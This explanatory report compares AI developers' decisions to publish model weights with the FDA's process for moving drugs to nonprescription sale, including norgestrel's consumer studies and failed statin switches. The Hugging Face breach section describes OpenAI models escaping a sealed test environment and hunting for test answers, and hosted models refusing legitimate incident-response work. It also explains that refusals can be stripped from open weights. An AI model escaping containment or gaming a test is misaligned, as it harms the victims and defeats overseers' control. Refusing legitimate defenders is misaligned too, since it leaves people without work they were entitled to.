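# Evidence Standards for Moving an AI Model Toward Open Weights

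## Open weights and the comparison with prescription medicines

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model produces from a given input. The company that trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model remotely, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta in the United States have published the weights of leading models. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are available only through a hosted service.

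A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to decide beforehand how much evidence of safety is enough. There is no agreed standard. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the American developer Thinking Machines explained its release of its Inkling model in July 2026, lists among its open questions what evidence should justify each move toward wider access.

Drug regulators have faced a similar decision for decades. When a manufacturer wants to sell a prescription medicine over the counter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask for studies of how ordinary people read the label and use the drug without a doctor. This section compares the two fields because AI developers have no comparably settled way to decide whether to release a model's weights.

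### What publication changes

Users of a hosted model send it requests and get answers through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). The weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can see the requests, limit their number and close accounts.

Publishing a model's weights ends that arrangement. A 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, describes the consequences. Other people can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, which lets a hospital or a bank avoid sending its records to an outside company but also hides misuse.

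Journalists and companies often confuse "open-weight" with "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Meta's Llama models are only open-weight, because they come with a restrictive licence and without training code. Inkling has a permissive licence, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation. Missing training data matters a great deal to an outsider trying to work out where a model's knowledge or biases come from, but much less to someone who wants to misuse the model, because the weights are enough to run and alter it.

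Downloading a model is also easier than running one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at about $25,000 each, not including the cost of servers. Most individuals won't buy this hardware, but they can rent it, and some small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

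According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model after its release, which deters casual users but not determined ones, since copies survive on private disks and other sites. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA points out that legal takedown demands have more effect on very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres.

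### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The user trains the model on a comparatively small set of new examples, and each pass adjusts the weights slightly so that the model behaves more like the examples. This takes far less data, computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. Developers use it to adapt a model to a minority language, for example, or to legal drafting. The same procedure can train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

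How much damage this does depends on whether the safeguards are in the model or in the provider's service. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The usual example is refusal, where the developer trains the model to decline a request for help with a weapon. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards too, but can remove them with further training. Service-level safeguards are part of the provider's system and are not included in the download. They may include a filter that checks requests and answers, or a ban on an account that keeps asking for malicious code.

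Researchers have found that refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, which a person with access to the weights can remove without fine-tuning. Thinking Machines therefore does not count refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. DeepSeek has drawn a similar conclusion for its own testing. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy, dated December 2026, under which the company assesses downloadable models separately from its hosted services and tests candidates for open release without service-level safeguards.

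Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may somewhat weaken useful abilities.

Users of hosted models also get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and they can weaken the safety training where the provider offers fine-tuning as a service. But a provider that notices the problem can change the system for every user at once.

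### Five steps of access

Between a model that nobody outside the company can use and one that anybody can download, five steps are worth telling apart:

1. Vetted users on a hosted service. The provider chooses who may send requests. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in this way, so that they could prepare their defences before a wider release.
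2. The monitored public. Anyone may use the hosted model, while the provider watches for misuse and can block it.
3. Hosted fine-tuning. Customers train the model further on their own data, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, works like this.
4. Download by approved parties. Named organisations receive a copy of the weights under an agreement.
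5. Download by anyone. This is open-weight release.

The largest change comes when approved parties can download the weights. Until then, the provider can revoke access, even from a customer who has trained the refusals out of a hosted model. After a download, the provider depends on a contract and on the recipient's security. Bengio and colleagues note that weights obtained by theft or leakage would pose risks similar to those of published ones, so a single careless recipient could turn a limited release into a general one.

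A developer can take the steps out of order, stop partway, or be on two at once. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the public version was meant to refuse worrying requests about cyberattacks, while users vetted under a "Trusted Access" programme could make them.

The phrase "staged release" is older than this ladder and originally meant releasing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but published only a much smaller version for fear that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. A May update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". OpenAI released a version with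 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. The pauses were meant to give people time to study each version and its effects before a stronger one followed.

Every public stage of the GPT-2 release was thus an irreversible open-weight release of a weaker model. Today "staged release" more often means offering one model to progressively larger groups, which is how Bengio and colleagues use it. The change affects what a developer can learn between stages. In 2019 OpenAI had to infer the likely uses of a larger model from the uses of a smaller one. A developer that widens access to a single hosted model can observe the model it plans to publish, but only with filters that will be gone after publication.

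OpenAI also tried letting approved parties download a model. In August 2019 it announced partnerships with four research institutions to analyse the unreleased full model, and published a legal agreement that others could use for sharing models. OpenAI planned to consider the institutions' findings when deciding on the final stage of the release.

Opinions of GPT-2's staged release differed. More than five groups had already replicated the model by that August, and Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been particularly useful for work so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent, which it did.

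### Prescription status in US law

Before 1938, Americans could buy any non-narcotic drug from a pharmacy without seeing a doctor. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of that year required labels with adequate directions for use. According to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, within two months the agency was identifying drugs for which nobody could write such directions, including the sulfa drugs, early treatments for bacterial infection. Patients would need a doctor for these drugs, but the Act had no rule for telling which drugs belonged in that group.

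Congress defined prescription drugs in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which President Truman signed on October 26, 1951. *Carl Durham, Champion of Pharmaceutical Reform* (North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, 2016) presents the law as a remedy for a market in which manufacturers decided which drugs needed a prescription and consumers could buy nearly anything. *The FDA and Plan B* (Reilly, 2006) shows that manufacturers also put prescription labels on many drugs that were safe to use without a doctor, because they could charge more for them. Reilly reads the 1951 law as giving manufacturers a common definition but leaving them to apply it. Congress did not require the FDA itself to approve new nonprescription drugs until 1962.

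Section 503(b)(1) of the Act defines prescription drugs, and the current wording is in the U.S. Code under *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. A drug needs a prescription if it is "not safe for use except under the supervision of a practitioner" licensed to administer it, whether because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, the method of its use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires, such as regular blood tests. A drug also needs a prescription if the FDA approved it on that condition. The government may lift the requirement when it is no longer necessary to protect public health.

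Under this test, the decision depends on what a doctor's supervision contributes, since a tablet that is safe under supervision may be unsafe without it. Nobody has to show that the drug is harmless. In practice, almost all new drugs start on prescription and stay there for several years before a manufacturer applies for a "switch", the industry's term for the move to open sale.

Safety without a doctor then depends heavily on the label, which by law must be written in terms an ordinary person is likely to read and understand. But a readable label does not guarantee sensible use. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) warns manufacturers that results from comprehension studies "do not predict consumer behavior". The FDA therefore often looks to an actual-use study, in which people obtain and take the drug unsupervised.

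### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Applied to AI, the legal test is whether a model is safe to use when the provider can no longer watch, filter or cut off its users. The main parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Medicine | AI model | Looseness in the match |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who supervises use | Provider of the hosted service | A doctor protects the patient; a provider must also protect other people from the user |
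| Label | Model card and other documentation | A label instructs the person taking the drug; a model card describes tests and intended uses, largely for developers |
| Actual-use study | Monitored access | People in the study have no doctor; users of the hosted model still have a provider |
| Withdrawal from sale | No equivalent once the weights are public | Copies remain in use |

The comparison with prescription medicines helps frame the question but doesn't settle it. Regulators have safely moved some medicines to open sale, but that isn't evidence that a given model is fit for download, nor would a drug that went wrong be evidence against it. Models also differ from medicines in three ways large enough that methods borrowed from medicine might fail.

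One difference is the harm to third parties. A person who misreads the label on a painkiller mostly hurts himself, whereas a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers hurts people who never chose to use it. Drug law offers little precedent for weighing such harm. Reilly examined the dispute over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, in which the FDA worried that sale without a prescription would change teenagers' sexual behaviour. He concluded that Congress in 1951 probably meant the prescription test to cover only medical harms, and that the 1962 law allowed social harms to be considered only if they are quantifiable, generally accepted and reasonably probable. It would be hard to show that many of the harms feared from open weights meet those conditions.

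Deliberate misuse also limits the comparison. Consumer studies of medicines look for mistakes by people who want the treatment to work. A clearer label can correct those mistakes, but it won't stop someone who intends to misuse the product. Drug regulators have faced this problem too. According to the FDA, abuse of amphetamines and barbiturates took more of its regulatory effort from the 1940s to the 1960s than all other drug problems combined. Prescription rules had not been enough to contain it, and in 1965 Congress passed a separate law for drugs with considerable potential for abuse.

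The last difference is that open weights cannot be recalled. If a medicine sold over the counter proves dangerous, its manufacturer can pull it from the shelves, and the tablets people already have at home run out or expire. Downloaded weights remain usable indefinitely, so a developer who discovers a fault a year after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

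## The studies a medicine must pass before sale without a prescription

When a company asks to sell a prescription medicine over the counter, clinical trials have usually already shown that the drug works. The company must then study consumers to show that people can manage the drug without a doctor. Health Canada's *Guidance on switching from prescription to non-prescription status* names four types of study: label comprehension, self-selection, actual use and human factors. Health Canada typically asks for one or more of these, while the FDA expects a label comprehension study for nearly every new switch and adds others where it sees a particular risk.

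Norgestrel is a useful case to follow through these studies because the FDA published its reviewers' disagreements with the manufacturer in detail. It is a daily contraceptive pill that contains a progestin (a synthetic hormone) and no oestrogen. The FDA approved it for prescription use in 1973. HRA Pharma applied in June 2022 to sell it without a prescription under the name Opill, and in July 2023 the FDA made it the first daily contraceptive pill approved for nonprescription sale in the United States. The FDA approved the switch even though the company had missed several targets and about a third of the participants in its main trial had given reports that could not have been true.

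### Label comprehension

A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the most important messages on a package. Researchers recruit a broad public, including people with no interest in the drug, because anyone might pick up the box in a shop. These studies usually have 300 to 600 participants, according to FDA's briefing document on norgestrel (FDA, 2023). About a third of them should have limited literacy, defined as reading at or below the level of an American eighth-grader (aged 13 or 14). Researchers measure this with a short reading test because years of schooling are a poor measure of reading ability.

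Participants read the label at their own pace and can look back at it while they answer. Many of the questions describe an imaginary customer. In one of the FDA's examples, Sally is pregnant and wants to take Drug X, and the participant must say whether that is okay or not okay. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks for a reason. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer when it is the correct one, since people who don't know the answer may choose it because it sounds responsible.

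The endpoint, the result researchers choose in advance to judge the study by, is the percentage of participants who understand a given message. A study can have several endpoints, one for each of the messages that matter most to safety or effectiveness.

With this design, a participant can answer correctly about Sally and still fail to notice that a warning applies to herself, which helps explain why the FDA warns against predicting behaviour from these scores.

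### How a study passes

Before the study starts, the company and the regulator set a target score based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The FDA's target is usually 90% for the most critical messages, while Health Canada generally expects at least 80% for major ones. A study passes only if the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in sampling, is above the target.

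Suppose that the target is 85% and that 450 of 500 participants answer correctly. The observed rate, *p*, is 90%. A common approximation for the lower limit, with *n* for the number of participants, is:

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives a lower limit of about 87%, and the study passes. Now suppose the researchers also test 100 people with limited literacy, and 90 answer correctly. The observed rate is still 90%, but with a fifth as many people the lower limit drops to about 84%, so that group misses the target.

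For norgestrel, HRA Pharma and the FDA calculated the limits by a stricter method, called exact or Clopper-Pearson. If the true rate were equal to the lower limit, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit remains near 87% for the group of 500 participants but falls to about 82% for the group of 100. A group of 100 would need at least 93 correct answers to pass an 85% target.

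The rule stops a company from passing on a lucky result in a small sample, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen sample. Companies generally recruit whoever is available through market research sites, and if too few of those people have limited literacy, the whole interval can be too high.

A study with several critical messages normally has to pass on all of them. If a company had a 90% chance of passing on each of 14 independent messages, its chance of passing on all 14 would be only 23%. The real chance would probably be higher, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. If a study misses a target, FDA reviewers consider how the misunderstanding would affect people and weigh that against the drug's benefits, so a miss does not automatically lead to rejection.

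Norgestrel's label had 14 critical messages, each with a comprehension target of 90%, and HRA Pharma tested them on 477 girls and women aged 11 to 50. By the FDA's count, seven messages missed the target. Nearly everyone understood that they should take one tablet every day (99%) and at the same time each day (98%). Only 83% understood that they needed a condom or other barrier for two days after a missed or late tablet, and the figure was 71% among people with limited literacy. Only 76% understood that norgestrel is not a morning-after pill. Although 92% understood that they should start a new pack without a break, that message narrowly failed because the lower confidence limit was 89%.

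The warning against use by anyone who has had breast cancer scored 84%. When the reviewers read the wrong answers, they found people had confused it with the label's milder warning that people with other cancers should ask a doctor first. With only the percentage, the company would not have known what to rewrite, which is why the FDA wants researchers to record answers word for word.

### Self-selection

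In a self-selection study, participants read the package to judge whether the drug is suitable for them. They answer a question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?", and the interviewer then asks why. Questions about medical history come afterwards, because asking them earlier would draw attention to the relevant warnings. A doctor may check the participant's decision with an examination or a laboratory test.

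Some of these studies recruit anyone who might want the drug. Others recruit only people who should not take it, usually without telling them why the researchers approached them. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts the participants into a two-by-two table. Here it is with invented numbers for 1,000 people:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is not suitable |
|---|---|---|
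| Person chooses the drug | A = 700 (correct) | B = 60 (incorrect) |
| Person declines the drug | C = 100 (incorrect) | D = 140 (correct) |

The FDA gives three possible endpoints, and on the same answers they produce very different scores:

- Accuracy among all participants, (A + D)/(A + B + C + D), is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%.
- Accuracy among those who chose the drug, A/(A + B), is 700 out of 760, or 92%.
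- Accuracy among those who should not take it, D/(B + D), is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

The choice of endpoint depends on which mistake does more damage. The 100 people in cell C go without a medicine they could have used, while the 60 in cell B may take one that injures them. Overall accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. The company therefore has to name its endpoint in the protocol, before anyone knows which one will look best.

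HRA Pharma's ACCESS trial of norgestrel shows that overall accuracy can be high even when most of the people who should decline a drug or ask a doctor first choose it anyway. The trial began with a self-selection phase of 1,772 people. The FDA's reviewers found that 1,483 correctly chose the drug, 67 chose it when they should not have, 197 did not choose it although they could have used it, and 25 correctly declined it or asked a doctor. Overall accuracy was 85%, and accuracy among those who chose the drug was 96%. But of the 92 people who should have declined it or asked a doctor first, only 25 (27%) did so. Because this group was so small, overall accuracy would still have been 84% if all 92 had chosen the drug.

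The same choice arises in any study of who should have access to an AI model. If nearly all users are harmless, researchers can learn very little about the few harmful ones from a high rate of appropriate use across the whole group.

HRA Pharma reported a much higher figure for the people who should have declined, 66 out of 78 (85%), although its lower limit of 75% was still below the 90% target. Part of the gap came from disagreements about who was medically suitable. The company also counted some people who said the drug was okay for them but then didn't buy it as having declined correctly. The FDA rejects that method because people decline to buy things for reasons unrelated to their health, such as price. But the 27% figure may be too low, because the trial gave participants no way to leave, ask their doctor and come back to decide, even though the label told some of them to ask a doctor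 before use.

The company ran a separate study of 206 women with current or past breast cancer. The FDA counted 195 of them, or 95%, as correctly declining norgestrel, and the lower limit of 91% passed the 90% target. This count treated four women as wrong because they said they would ask a doctor, when the label told them not to use the drug at all. The reviewers then tried an even stricter count, which left out 12 women who could not have children and marked as wrong four others who had given the right answer for an unrelated reason. That lowered the result to 92%, with a lower limit of 88%, which would have failed. Only ten of the 206 women had limited literacy, so neither count gives much evidence about that group.

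Together with the label study, these results support the FDA's warning about comprehension, since comprehension scores underestimated how well women would follow one warning and overestimated it for another. Only 84% of participants from the general public understood the breast cancer warning, yet 95% of women with the disease acted on it. In the label study, 86% of participants understood that a woman with unexplained vaginal bleeding, which can be a sign of cancer, should ask a doctor first. But in ACCESS, 17 of the 25 women who had such bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor failed to apply the warning to themselves. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different versions of the label. A plausible explanation is that a woman treated for breast cancer has already heard about hormones from her oncologist, while one with irregular bleeding may not think of it as a medical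 condition.

The FDA similarly warns that self-selection, a person's decision that a drug is suitable for her, does not necessarily predict whether she will use it or use it correctly.

### Actual use

An actual-use study lets people take the drug home. Participants typically buy it in a pharmacy with only the packaging to guide them, and researchers follow what they do over weeks or months. Anyone who might want the drug should be able to join. These studies usually have no comparison group. The endpoints vary with the drug and may include how often people follow the dosing directions, whether they stop or see a doctor when the label tells them to, what side effects they have, and whether they misuse the product.

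No such study fully reproduces an ordinary purchase. Participants sign consent forms, keep diaries and talk to nurses, all of which can remind them to behave well. Researchers also have to protect participants, so in ACCESS nobody with a history of cancer could take norgestrel home, even if she had decided it was suitable for her. Two participants with cancers that the hormone might worsen tried to buy it, and the staff turned them away. This was right, but it meant the trial could not observe what happens to the people a wrong decision would hurt most.

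ACCESS was HRA Pharma's second attempt, after it ended an earlier trial because of technical failures in the electronic diary. ACCESS ran from September 2019 to August 2021 at 36 sites, 25 of them retail pharmacies. Participants paid $10 for a 28-day pack or $20 for three. Of the 955 people who obtained the drug, 883 recorded using it. They were to fill in a diary on a phone or tablet for 24 weeks, and nurses phoned them seven times. Forty-seven percent dropped out or lost contact before the end.

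While checking the diaries, the FDA's reviewers found that 261 of the 883 users, or 30%, had reported taking more tablets than they had received. The table below gives HRA Pharma's main results and the FDA's recalculation, which counted all of these people as using the drug incorrectly.

| What the diaries measured | Target for lower limit | HRA Pharma's result | FDA's recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
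| Days on which users took a tablet | 85% | 93% | 62% |
| Users who took a tablet on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| Doses taken within three hours of the usual time | 80% | 96% | 64% |

Even on the company's figures, the share of users who took the tablet on at least 85% of days missed its target, because the lower limit was 82%. The FDA considered this share the most meaningful measure. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* nonetheless cites the 85% and 96% as high adherence rates, and says they suggest that women can use such pills effectively without a health professional's direct involvement.

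The true rates probably lie between the two sets of figures, but nobody can say where. When the FDA left out the 261 people, the results hardly changed (92%, 83% and 95%). That calculation assumes that everyone else reported accurately, but a woman who bought plenty of packs could have exaggerated for months without exceeding her supply. Karen Murry, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of Nonprescription Drugs, explained the approval in *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023). She adds that 39% of the participants whose totals were possible had still reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day. She thought people had probably over-reported rather than swallowed extra pills, but she couldn't be certain.

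The diary's design gave participants several reasons to over-report. It asked up to four times whether the participant had taken another tablet, and it let her fill in days as much as ten days late. HRA Pharma paid participants for each day they completed, whether or not they had taken the drug, so someone who had run out could keep earning money without buying another pack. The company later interviewed 76 of the 261. Almost half said they had over-reported by accident, and 23 said they had got extra pills elsewhere. The interviews took place one to three years after enrollment, and the FDA gave them little weight. Neither the company nor the agency established the cause.

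The provider of a hosted AI model has an advantage here because its servers record the requests, so it doesn't have to ask people what they did.

### Human factors

Some medicines come with a device, such as an inhaler or injector, and people can choose the right drug but still fail to get it into the body. Health Canada may ask for a human factors study of these products, in which the intended consumers handle the product in the kind of place where they would normally use it. Researchers check whether consumers understand the packaging and instructions, whether they can operate the device safely, and whether the device works as it should.

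The most useful result of a human factors study is often a list of the steps where people make mistakes, because the manufacturer can then redesign the device instead of adding another warning. The study covers only handling, so it doesn't test whether someone should be taking the drug or will still be using it properly in six months. Norgestrel is an ordinary tablet, and the FDA's account of HRA Pharma's evidence includes no human factors study.

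### Why the FDA approved norgestrel anyway

In May 2023 the FDA asked two committees of outside advisers to review the evidence at a joint meeting. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) records a vote of 17 to 0 that the benefits of sale without a prescription exceeded the risks. The members discussed how to run a better trial, for example with daily reminders at the time of the dose and payment that didn't depend on the number of diary entries, but they did not want to delay the drug to run one. According to Murry, they generally explained their votes by citing their own clinical or scientific experience and the likely benefit to public health, and showed little concern about the problems in the consumer studies.

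Murry took those problems more seriously. She called the decision to approve norgestrel despite the implausible diaries the most difficult part of the process. Her argument compared the drug with what women would otherwise use and did not depend on the diaries being accurate.

Researchers measure contraceptive failure with the Pearl Index, roughly the number of pregnancies among 100 women using a method for a year. Excluding women who had reported impossible doses, the index in ACCESS was 4.4, with a wide confidence interval of 1.9 to 8.8 because the trial was small. Murry expected an index of perhaps 7 or somewhat more in ordinary use. She gave a range of 14 to 28 for condoms and spermicides, the methods already sold without a prescription. When they joined ACCESS, 35% of the women were using no contraception. Based on what all the participants had been using before the trial, their average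 expected failure rate was about 40% in a year. Norgestrel would improve on that rate even if women took it rather carelessly.

She then weighed this against the harm from wrong decisions. Some women with hormone-sensitive cancers would probably buy the pill, and a few might get worse as a result. But such cancers are uncommon before age 40, and most of the women who had chosen wrongly in the breast cancer study were seeing a doctor at least twice a year. Murry concluded that preventing many unintended pregnancies probably outweighed this harm.

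The company also changed the packaging to address two of the messages people had misunderstood. It agreed to print a reminder about back-up contraception on the blister pack, where a woman who has missed a tablet will see it, and to state on the front of the box that norgestrel is not an emergency contraceptive.

The consumer studies thus did more to improve the label than to settle the decision. The FDA could accept weak evidence about behaviour because it had strong evidence on other points: doctors had prescribed norgestrel for decades, its dangers were familiar and mostly small, and the alternatives were clearly worse. A developer about to publish the weights of a new AI model would struggle to make the same argument, because the model has no comparable record of use.

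### Statins, where the switch failed

Companies have tried for more than 25 years to get statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, approved for sale without a prescription in the United States. Buyers have to do much more to use a statin properly than to use a contraceptive. High cholesterol causes no symptoms, so people need a blood test to know whether they have it. They also have to judge their overall risk of heart disease, take the drug for years, and have another test to check whether it is working.

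*Lifecycle Management Through the Rx-to-OTC Switch*, a textbook from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, traces Merck's attempts to sell lovastatin (Mevacor) without a prescription. Merck applied for the switch in 1999. By 2005 it had added what it called a self-management system, and it tested the label in an actual-use study named CUSTOM. For a later self-selection study, SELECT, it added a panel to the package to help people decide whether the drug was right for them.

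The FDA's advisers voted against the switch by 20 to 3 in 2005 and by 10 to 2 in 2007, and the agency did not approve it. A recurring objection was that too many people chose the drug without meeting the label's conditions on age, cholesterol level and other heart risks.

Pfizer's plan to sell low-dose atorvastatin (Lipitor) without a prescription failed at a later stage of use. In an actual-use trial, the company gave the drug to about 1,200 people, who were supposed to check their cholesterol and act on the result. Not enough of them did, and Pfizer announced in July 2015 that the trial had failed and abandoned the plan.

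Norgestrel's evidence on daily use was arguably no better, so study quality cannot fully explain the different outcomes. The consequences of a mistake also differed. A woman who takes norgestrel irregularly is usually still better protected than she would be with nothing. Because high cholesterol usually causes no symptoms, someone who takes a low-dose statin without checking the result may believe it is enough when he needs a stronger treatment.

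### Open sale with a condition attached

Until recently, American law allowed a drug to be sold without a prescription only if the label alone was enough to guide people. In December 2024 the FDA created an intermediate status, the "additional condition for nonprescription use". FDA (2024) defines it as a condition that the company puts in place, beyond the label, to make sure that people choose the drug appropriately, use it appropriately, or both.

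FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) gives the example of a questionnaire that a customer must complete successfully before she can buy or use the drug. An unsuitable customer therefore faces a barrier instead of a printed warning that she can overlook. At least one company, Petros, has been developing a system that would also verify customers' identity.

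Companies are not meant to use the condition to avoid fixing a bad label. HBW Insight's *Before Asking FDA For Novel OTC Switch* reports that Theresa Michele, who directed the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, told companies to establish first that the label alone would not be enough. PolicyRisk's *OTC Drug Rules Delayed to March* reports that the rule requires a company to tell the FDA if the condition fails once the drug is on sale, and allows a prescription version to stay on the market even if it is identical except for the condition. People who cannot pass the questionnaire can therefore still get the drug through a doctor. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the rule in its *Comments on the FDA's Proposed Rule Regarding Nonprescription Drug Products*.

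Of the five steps of access to an AI model, download by approved parties is the most like selling a medicine only after checking the customer. The seller of a medicine can repeat the check when the customer comes back for another pack, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights never needs to return.

The government postponed the rule's effective date to March 2025 and then, according to FR Tracker (2025), to May 27 of that year. As of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug with an additional condition, so there is no evidence from actual sales on whether a questionnaire keeps people who shouldn't take a medicine from buying it.

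## The view that openness should be presumed and restriction justified

Many AI developers and researchers think a developer should be free to publish a model's weights unless someone can show that doing so would cause serious harm. They argue that restrictions would give up large benefits, and that the danger a particular release adds is usually small or unproven. Prescription medicines have the opposite default, since a drug stays on prescription unless the company that wants to sell it over the counter provides enough evidence for the switch.

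### What open weights offer

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest academic account of the benefits of open weights. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models. The paper begins with who controls a model's behaviour. The company behind a hosted model decides alone what the model will and won't do, whereas anyone with the weights can change the model to follow different rules.

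Ben Brooks made the same point more sharply in a 2025 guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. He warned of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work but "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. An auditor can look for hidden faults before a hospital relies on it. A scientist can repeat an old experiment on the same model, which is often impossible with hosted models because their providers retire them. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behavior, needs a model without safety filters. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open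 models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Brooks argues that running a model in-house protects privacy with a technical guarantee instead of a provider's promise. He also thinks local experts know what their work requires better than a distant laboratory does. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These figures show a lot of experimentation, but they don't measure how many of the versions are used.

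Kapoor and colleagues attach caveats to most of these benefits. Inspection is limited without the training data. Developers of open models rarely see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. And open weights may increase competition among companies that build on models without reducing a few firms' control over chips.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument that open models help defenders. An AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

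The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Their analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials it contained left the company.

More details came out over the next two weeks. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models that refused much of the investigative work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, both closed, and an open model did the work instead. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's closed models, which had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

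This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can lock out defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing every model. Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on open weights. Hosted providers could approve incident responders in advance, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Access programme, although responders would still have to send their data to an outside company. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

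### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. An open model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step analysis, to be repeated for each kind of misuse. One of their two worked examples was fake intimate images of real people:

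1. Identify the threat. The culprits are typically individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several of them.
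4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users had fine-tuned image models to depict particular people, non-experts could then use the results, and there were already real victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread, but authorities can go after versions made specially for this purpose.
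6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

The paper concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here, but not for automated searches for software flaws. This was because attackers already had tools for those searches, nobody had shown that they were succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

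They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They judged those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

Karen Murry of the FDA reasoned similarly about norgestrel when she compared the pill with what women would otherwise use. But she had measured failure rates for condoms and spermicides, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had few comparable numbers for AI misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. OpenAI made this comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave added harm more weight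 than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene after release.

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws is out of date because it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI's models have since found and exploited a previously unknown flaw without anyone asking them to attack a real company. Those models were closed, but in the same month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes as an open-weight model with frontier-level performance. Someone would have to work through the six steps again to know the marginal risk today.

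The method has two acknowledged limits. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether to publish. It also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### The NTIA report and what followed

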